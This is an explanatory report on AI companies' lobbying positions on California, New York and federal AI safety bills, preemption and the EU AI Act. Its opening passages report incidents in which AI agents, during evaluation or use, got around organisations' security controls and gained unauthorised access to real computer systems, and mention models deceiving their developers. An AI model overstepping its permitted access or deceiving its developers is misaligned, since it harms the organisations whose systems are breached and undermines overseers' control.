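OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which the company published on its website on 9 September 2026. He asked Congress to pass the rules before it adjourned, and drew their content largely from the June blueprint. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, even if that meant slower progress in capabilities.

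Lehane's clearest addition was a September proposal that developers promptly notify any organisation in writing if their models, during development or evaluation, get around its security controls and gain significant access to its protected systems or confidential information. The June plan covered incidents involving deployed models, so it may not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation.

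Anthropic's June definition of a critical incident has a similar gap. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its proposed rule would probably not have required that report unless the damage was large or the models had deceived the company.

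A company's proposal does not show which other rules it would accept. Lehane said that OpenAI would support serious bills even if it would have designed them differently. He endorsed four California bills that day and wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The June blueprint gives CAISI no power to block a release, but it does not show whether OpenAI would oppose a bill that granted that power.

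## Company positions on California's SB 1047 and later state laws

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, nine months after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The bill would have required developers to write and follow their own safety plans, and made them accountable to the state if they failed to, but it did not require a licence. Several companies responded with signed letters about the bill, which are much more specific than anything their leaders had said to Congress.

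### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Supporters told The Markup that this would exclude the vast majority of start-ups (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). The bill targeted "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused more than $500 million in damage.

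SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test a model for dangerous abilities and control the risks. The developer would also have had to be able to shut the model down completely. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, though the developer could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. Early versions of the bill also required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, objected to that clause in May 2024.

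SB 1047 originally let the state seek large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Employees could report dangerous models to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and employers could not stop them. A committee strengthened that protection in June, after Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their stock options.

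Two other parts of the bill had less to do with developers. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of computing power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis defined a "computing cluster" as machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public cloud for researchers and others who could not afford their own machines.

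### What the companies objected to

In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be liable for how other people used them. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

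A legislative analysis described these positions more mildly, listing Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Transformer also found that all the major AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade associations that did, though it cautioned that members do not necessarily agree with everything their association does.

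OpenAI's letter came late, on 21 August. OpenAI (2024) supported developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them, because biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security. It warned that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts and that engineers might leave California. It suggested that states focus on bias in hiring, deepfakes, and building data centres and power plants.

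Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That is nearly right. OpenAI named the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but it objected to who would enforce them and did not say whether the duties were too heavy. It also cited three bills in Congress that it supported, which would have backed a federal testing institute, access to research computing and AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to take any safety measures.

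Elon Musk wrote on 26 August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass SB 1047. The blog Astral Codex Ten lists his company xAI among the bill's supporters.

The table sets the main objections beside the clauses concerned and shows what happened to each clause when legislators amended the bill in August.

| Clause | Objection | After the August 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|
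| Safety protocol and tests | Meta: no agreed benchmarks exist | Kept, but "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe became "reasonable care" |
| Full shutdown | California Chamber of Commerce: an obstacle to open-source models | Kept; an earlier change had limited it to copies under the developer's control |
| Liability for harm done by users | Meta: developers cannot prevent every misuse | Kept; the quality of the protocol would count in judging the developer's care |
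| Penalties before any harm | Anthropic: the state may be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe | Much narrower, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| New state agency, the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic: a vague mandate and no experience of building models | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
| State enforcement on weapons risks | OpenAI: a federal matter | Kept |
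| Yearly audits | Anthropic: ambiguous wording could distract auditors from safety | Kept |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Anthropic: duplicates federal requirements | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Anthropic: too broad, and covers contractors | Anthropic still considered it too broad |
| Perjury for false statements to the state | More than 130 start-up founders: developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Removed |

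Meta was right that testing methods were immature, as Amodei had told the Senate a year earlier. The founders were wrong that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee harm, since the clause punished lying to the state. The Markup noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about whistleblowers in their long letters, although the whistleblower clause would have directly affected these companies.

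### Anthropic's amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form but would support it if legislators made all of its proposed changes. The most important change would have replaced most enforcement before a disaster with liability afterward. Under Anthropic's version, a developer had to publish a safety protocol but could choose its contents. The state could act in advance only if the developer failed to publish or follow the protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider how good the protocol had been.

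Anthropic also asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division, the customer checks, a clause on uniform pricing for computing power, and all criminal penalties. It wanted developers to have 15 days to report a safety incident instead of the bill's 72 hours. It proposed that the developer of a dangerous model keep a minimal number of copies under high security instead of being ordered to delete it.

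Legislators accepted part of this. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original and what his company had wanted. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Astral Codex Ten says Anthropic ultimately came out in support, which slightly overstates its position. Anthropic's first letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in the subject line and OpenAI's had "OPPOSE", but Amodei's letter to Newsom had no such label, and he did not ask Newsom in it to sign the bill.

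The amendments Anthropic sought to SB 1047 can be seen as weakening the bill or as making it workable. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported that they would give California's government less power over AI labs. Under the amended bill, a developer could have written a minimal safety protocol and followed it, and the state would have had few ways to intervene before someone was harmed. Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and said they met the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

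Anthropic had a good argument from experience. Its leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience of frontier models could easily have made the wrong tests mandatory. But liability is a poor deterrent for the harms this bill addressed. A company that has contributed to thousands of deaths may not be able to pay the damages, and a court case comes too late for the victims. The amendments removed real risks of bad regulation, but also much of the state's ability to prevent a catastrophe.

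Wiener's amendments did not win over the rest of the industry. Two days after Amodei's letter, CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, circulated a coalition letter arguing that the amendments left most of the bill's core problems in place. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto, partly on the grounds that the bill would impose liability "regardless of culpability". This claim is hard to reconcile with the amended text. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* summarises the duty as taking "reasonable care", so a developer who had taken such care would have met it.

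### The votes and the veto

The state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Both houses passed the amended bill at the end of August by roughly three to one, so it had lost some support although the amendments made it milder. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Governor Gavin Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, without considering whether a developer used the model in a high-risk setting.

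Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he shared the industry's worry about innovation and had publicly warned that spring against overregulation. The letters therefore do not show that any company caused the veto. There is better evidence that Anthropic influenced the August amendments, because it made its requests in writing, the new text included many of them, and Wiener publicly acknowledged their source.

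### How the training-data law became vaguer

Newsom signed AB 2013 the same weekend. The law requires generative AI developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill through the legislature using committee analyses, which summarise the arguments for and against a bill at each stage.

The first revisions broadened the bill to cover personal information and statistics about the datasets. Opponents then raised concerns about technical feasibility, vague definitions and trade secrets. Legislators narrowed the definition of AI and replaced the requirement for "a description" of each dataset with one for "a high-level summary". Later they let developers give general ranges instead of numbers and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft. After more criticism in the state Senate, they limited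 the bill to generative AI and to the original developer of a system.

Lobbying probably contributed to the changes, since each came after objections that it partly answered. But Shen and colleagues do not name the companies or associations that asked for each change, and a bill that covered all AI may have needed narrowing anyway. They also note that the law has no enforcement provisions of its own.

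As a result, companies can satisfy the law without revealing much. OpenAI wrote that it uses publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. An author or customer can learn almost nothing from this. Google posted a single brief statement covering products from Search to YouTube. Anthropic's document was the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues judge that even this would not help anyone protect their personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

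### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It did not argue for or against any bill, but Wiener was already working on SB 53, which drew on the same ideas.

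The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. That vote is little evidence of support for the final law, because it came before Wiener turned SB 53 into a broad transparency bill, as Bennett (2025) shows in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. In July an Assembly committee voted 9 to none to add mandatory third-party audits despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The version that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 no longer required the audits.

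SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to release a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical incidents, normally within 15 days. It protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 turns the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

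Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* observed that Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be fighting Wiener, and a Meta spokesman called the bill a step in the right direction. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

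New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, was stricter at first. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that month that the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller firms.

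New York Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The law is stricter than California's in one respect, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed it in December, and both also asked for a federal law.

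Even a light transparency bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the companies. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House told the majority leader that it categorically opposed the bill.

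This table shows what six companies did about four of the laws and bills. A dash marks a position that is not documented.

| | SB 1047 | AB 2013, once in force | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Published a brief summary | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance | Expressed support at signing |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Published a more detailed summary | Endorsed | Worried about its breadth in June, expressed support at signing |
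| Google | Opposed unless amended | Published a brief summary | — | — |
| Meta | Opposed | — | A step in the right direction | — |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral, preferred a national law | — | — | — |
| xAI | Supported | Sued to block it | — | — |

### Changed views or lighter laws?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. A developer must say what it does about severe risks and then do it, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta had already promised to do. Neither law requires a developer to be able to shut down its models or to hire an auditor, and neither creates a new standard of liability for catastrophes.

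SB 53's lighter duties are probably enough to explain Meta's friendlier tone. In 2024 Meta had objected to tests without agreed standards and to liability for other people's misuse. SB 53 contains neither, so Meta could welcome it without changing its position.

OpenAI's shift is harder to explain by the lighter requirements of later bills. In a 2024 letter to Wiener, it said that states should not regulate the catastrophic risks of frontier models at all, an objection that would apply to lighter state laws too. Its support for New York's RAISE Act sixteen months later means either that it had changed its view of what states should do, or that the burden on developers had mattered more to it in 2024 than it indicated in the letter. The jump in capabilities that OpenAI cited when it endorsed four California bills in September 2026 came too late to explain its support for the RAISE Act.

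SB 53 contains most of what Anthropic asked for in its July 2024 letter, including the published plan, the penalties for dishonesty and the 15-day deadline. It lacks the liability that Anthropic had then called the core of its proposal. In August 2024 Amodei wrote that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices", and that harder incentives were essential. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which consisted mostly of transparency requirements. The company presumably thought this was the best law California could pass after the veto, but it was accepting less than its own stated minimum.

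Anthropic's later demand for binding rules looks less like a reversal in light of the same letter, in which Amodei wrote that a more prescriptive system might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once developers and regulators knew which practices worked. He asked for such a system in June 2026, slightly sooner than that and before the field of independent evaluators had matured.

The argument over liability returned in Illinois in 2026, this time with OpenAI and Anthropic openly on opposite sides. OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, a bill that would have protected a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic harm if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 1047 would instead have used a developer's safety plan as evidence of whether it had been careful enough. In its June blueprint, two months after the dispute became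 public, OpenAI said it did not want "blanket" protection from liability.

California legislators have also proposed rules for who would audit AI developers. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but its 2025 version did not require developers to hire one. SB 813, as first introduced, offered developers some protection in lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their safety practices. This would have let companies limit their liability in advance, which they had failed to secure in SB 1047. Both bills could help create the independent evaluators that companies say are lacking when they oppose mandatory audits.

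## Company positions on federal preemption of state AI laws

When New York adopted the RAISE Act, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a federal law. Such a law could add to the state rules or replace them with weaker ones, depending on how it treats state laws already in force. Since 2025, congressional Republicans, the White House and a bipartisan pair of House members have each tried to settle how federal law should treat those state laws.

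### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but Congress usually decides how much state law a statute displaces. It can include a clause naming the kinds of state rules the statute overrides. Without such a clause, courts can still block a state law that conflicts with the federal one, for example because nobody could obey both. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill of March 2026 would have displaced state laws only to the extent that they conflicted with it. A stricter state rule often survives this conflict test, since a company can obey both laws by following the stricter one.

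Congress can also override state rules without writing any of its own, for example by passing a simple moratorium. A president cannot do this alone. An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue a state or withhold money from it, but the state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it or the state legislature changes it.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, and the bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

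Amodei's New York Times article against the moratorium appeared that June, while the Senate was considering the bill. He accepted that a patchwork of state laws could be a burden. But he thought AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that a ten-year ban would leave the public with neither state rules nor a national policy. He also wrote that a federal transparency standard could later supersede state laws, so he was willing in 2025 to accept preemption if Congress replaced the state laws it removed.

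Other companies favored federal preemption. OpenAI and Google had already asked the White House for it that March. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. That report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than a signed letter. But Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that a ban on state rules would hold AI back.

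The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025, but the count overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose, and Blackburn, who proposed the removal, had briefly agreed to a five-year version. Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

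### The executive order and Colorado's AI Act

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the technology industry welcomed the order and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over it.

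Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order could not do so by itself, but the task force could ask a court to. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

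Colorado's act, passed in 2024, was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a milder law based mainly on notice to consumers. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

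The suits may have hastened the rewrite, but the legislature had already postponed the act in 2025 after businesses objected. xAI supported SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes, but sued over state laws on discrimination and training data.

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework recommending a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The framework did not change any state law.

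### The three-year freeze

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people and businesses used AI. In its analysis *US Federal*, the law firm DLA Piper expected many state laws to survive, including those on companion chatbots.

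In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing body, $100 million a year to write voluntary standards. But the audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the freeze after three years, unless Congress renewed them.

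Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt California's training data law, AB 2013. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling.

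In a letter of 16 June, 203 state legislators warned that companies would use the clause to challenge many kinds of state laws in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. The worry is reasonable because a law on how a hospital uses AI may require the developer to test the model differently, and a company could then argue that the law regulates development.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. Microsoft belongs to both, though it may not have agreed with every clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

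OpenAI's federal plan from the same month was closer to the draft than Anthropic's. Anthropic had made strong federal rules its condition for displacing state laws, and the draft probably did not meet that condition because the standards it assigned to CAISI were voluntary.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes rising duties for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations:

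- All of them would publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and over $50 million in revenue in the past three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an independent compliance audit every year.
- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and over $5 billion in revenue in the same period, would also keep a licensed outside body to assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

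The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't include this power or the audits, so in these respects the bill is much stricter than the state laws it would displace.

Section 9 of the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. It appears to cover existing laws too, because it also forbids states to enforce such rules, and the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Unlike the June draft, Section 9 has no expiry date.

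Section 9 also covers more developers than the federal duties do. Those duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state could not make the developer of a smaller model report a dangerous incident, and federal law would not require a report either. This gap could grow because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds.

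The clause is narrow in that the three areas do not include liability for catastrophes, protection for whistleblowers or a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. On a plain reading, states could still pass laws on these subjects, including the ban that New York's legislature first approved. Section 9 also exempts laws of general application, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and rules on what state governments buy.

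OpenAI supported part of the bill in September, when a senior executive endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It is unclear from this endorsement whether OpenAI also wanted Section 9, although the clause resembles what the company proposed in June.

### After the midterms

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the bill had only been referred to two House committees by then. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November.

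Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes Section 9 to floor preemption, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models.

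Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. The new House is likely to be more open to a federal floor, meaning minimum rules that states can exceed. But President Trump could veto the bill, and his administration has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws.

### The case for one rule and the case for state laws

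*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a 1 December debate in Washington between three people who have fought over federal preemption proposals. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade association CCIA, said preemption was not an objective in itself and that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". He cited laws that make services verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it as an example of conflicting duties. He also warned that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

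These problems mostly arise outside the frontier safety laws. For example, a company that reports an incident within New York's deadline generally meets California's longer one too. The frontier laws also impose their main duties on the largest companies. Schruers has a stronger case about AI law as a whole, because his association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone.

The interstate argument applies more directly to frontier developers. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule can change what people in Texas use, though Texans had no vote on it. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who debated Schruers on behalf of the states, thinks the federal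 government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Fiefia mainly argued that states have acted because Congress has not. He called them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on, and he opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The history of the federal bills supports him. DLA Piper's analysts, whom Hendrix cites, found that the June draft's rules for developers appeared to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would probably have had no such laws to draw on.

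Butler, also on the panel, would accept a national standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections and left courts to resolve direct conflicts. He and Schruers both want federal rules, but Schruers wants the same rules everywhere, while Butler would leave states room to add more. None of the three expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia and Butler doubted one would pass within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how far it would go.

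### One audit rule under three federal laws

Suppose a state requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor twice a year. Suppose also that a company selling its models there earned $600 million last year and has spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would count as a large developer but not a very large one.

Under a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025, the state could not enforce its rule for ten years and no federal rule would replace it, so the company would not have to undergo audits during that time.

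Full preemption, as in the July version of Section 9, would also override the state rule, but federal law would require one audit a year. The company would have half as many audits as the state wanted. In a state without an audit law, the public would gain a yearly audit.

If the federal law were a floor, its audit requirement would apply everywhere and the stricter state rule would stand. The company would need two audits a year, one of which could probably satisfy both laws. Because the company sells the same models in every state, one strict state would in effect set the rule for the country. The company could have uniform duties only by following the strictest state's rule.

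A federal floor also requires courts to make difficult comparisons. If a state required two audits a year but let developers choose auditors with financial ties to them, its rule would be stricter than the federal one on frequency but weaker on independence. A court would have to decide whether the state rule was "more protective" overall.

A company that says it supports a federal standard could want one audit instead of two, one audit instead of none, or a guaranteed minimum that states may exceed. A supporter of the moratorium could also say this if the standard were to come later. Readers can tell these positions apart only if the company also says what should happen to stricter state laws.

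The table sets out what the six companies have said or done on this question. A dash marks a position that is not documented.

| | The 2025 moratorium | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Had asked for federal law to override state AI laws; Altman wanted one "light touch" framework | Proposed displacing state laws on frontier risks; backed mandatory audits; said states should act until Congress does |
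| Anthropic | Opposed it, but would accept a federal transparency standard that superseded state laws | Would displace state laws only if federal rules were strong enough (June 2026); then wanted a minimum that states could exceed (November 2026) |
| Google | Had asked for preemption; lobbyists reportedly urged its passage | — |
| Meta | Lobbyists reportedly urged its passage | — |
| Microsoft | Lobbyists reportedly urged its passage; its chief scientist criticised it | — |
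| xAI | — | Sued over Colorado's AI Act |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both become more supportive of state AI regulation since 2025, but OpenAI supports state action only until Congress acts. Trahan's outline would keep stricter state laws, so OpenAI would have to drop the part of its June plan that preempts them in order to support it.

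## Lobbying over the EU AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a single law for the European Union. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It contained almost nothing on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers spent much of the next five years lobbying over how far the law should cover those models.

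The Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each adopt a position. Negotiators from all three institutions then agree on a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. A company can lobby any of the three institutions, or a national government at home.

### What European records contain

Anyone can ask the Commission for its documents, including papers from lobbyists and officials' notes of meetings. Members of the European Parliament do not have to answer such requests, as *Byte by byte* (2023) points out. Its publisher, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, obtained papers from the 2023 trilogues through the Swedish government instead. The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025) used Irish records to trace OpenAI's meetings in autumn 2024 with officials who were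 preparing to enforce the Act. Leaks reveal some of what these requests miss, but the person leaking chooses what the public sees.

Senior Commission officials also disclose their meetings with lobbyists. In January 2025 the Commission began publishing minutes as well, and extended the disclosure requirement from 400 officials to around 1,500, according to Euronews (2025). US lobbying reports name only the chamber or agency contacted, so European records give more detail about who met whom.

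US reports give better spending data than the EU Transparency Register, where organisations declare their yearly lobbying costs in bands. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) notes that many organisations update their entries only once a year. Campaign groups that add up the figures use the lowest value in nearly every band, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green MEP, complains that registration is not legally mandatory and that the register has no effective sanctions. Declared figures can be too high as well as too low. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a study by the German campaign group LobbyControl, found at least 16 implausibly high budgets among 189 companies and associations that declared €1 million or more.

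The same study puts Meta's yearly lobbying spending at €10 million or more, Amazon's at €9 million, Apple's at €8 million and Microsoft's at €7 million. These sums cover lobbying on all subjects, not just AI, and include publicity campaigns, which the standard US method leaves out. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on US federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). US spending is reported quarterly, but the European figures are yearly bands, so they cannot show whether a company spent more during a particular negotiation.

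### OpenAI's 2022 paper

Three OpenAI employees first met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) later quoted one official as saying that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

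That September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper with suggested wording. TIME published it in June 2023 alongside Perrigo's article. The table compares its main requests with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

| What OpenAI asked for | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems if the provider rules out high-risk uses, checks for misuse and takes reasonable steps against it | A system is not high-risk merely because it is general-purpose, but providers of general-purpose models have duties of their own |
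| Drop a proposal to treat a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text for human work, and rely on labelling rules | No such category; providers must mark AI-generated output so that machines can detect it |
| Let providers make a system safer without a new official assessment | No general exemption for safety changes, though providers can plan changes in advance |
| In hiring and education, cover systems that make decisions, not tools that help draft job descriptions or exam questions | Exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks |

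OpenAI had a good argument for part of its first request. A draft from the French government, which then chaired the Council, would have denied the exemption to any provider with "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI pointed out that a company could keep the exemption by not looking for misuse.

However, OpenAI's proposed replacement relied heavily on the company's own judgment. OpenAI called its safeguards "industry-leading" and did not propose any outside checks on them. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the message was "trust us to self-regulate".

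Perrigo reports that several of OpenAI's proposals were included in the "final text", but in June 2023 that text was only the Parliament's negotiating position. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of the dropped proposal on human-like text, "They got what they asked for."

The match does not prove that OpenAI caused it. Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same treatment of general-purpose systems, and both had lobbied in Brussels for longer. Some MEPs had their own objections, including Axel Voss, a German conservative, who argued that a high-risk label for systems like ChatGPT would catch many harmless activities. The Council at first went against OpenAI's requests. Three months after receiving the paper, it proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and kept the misuse clause that OpenAI wanted to delete.

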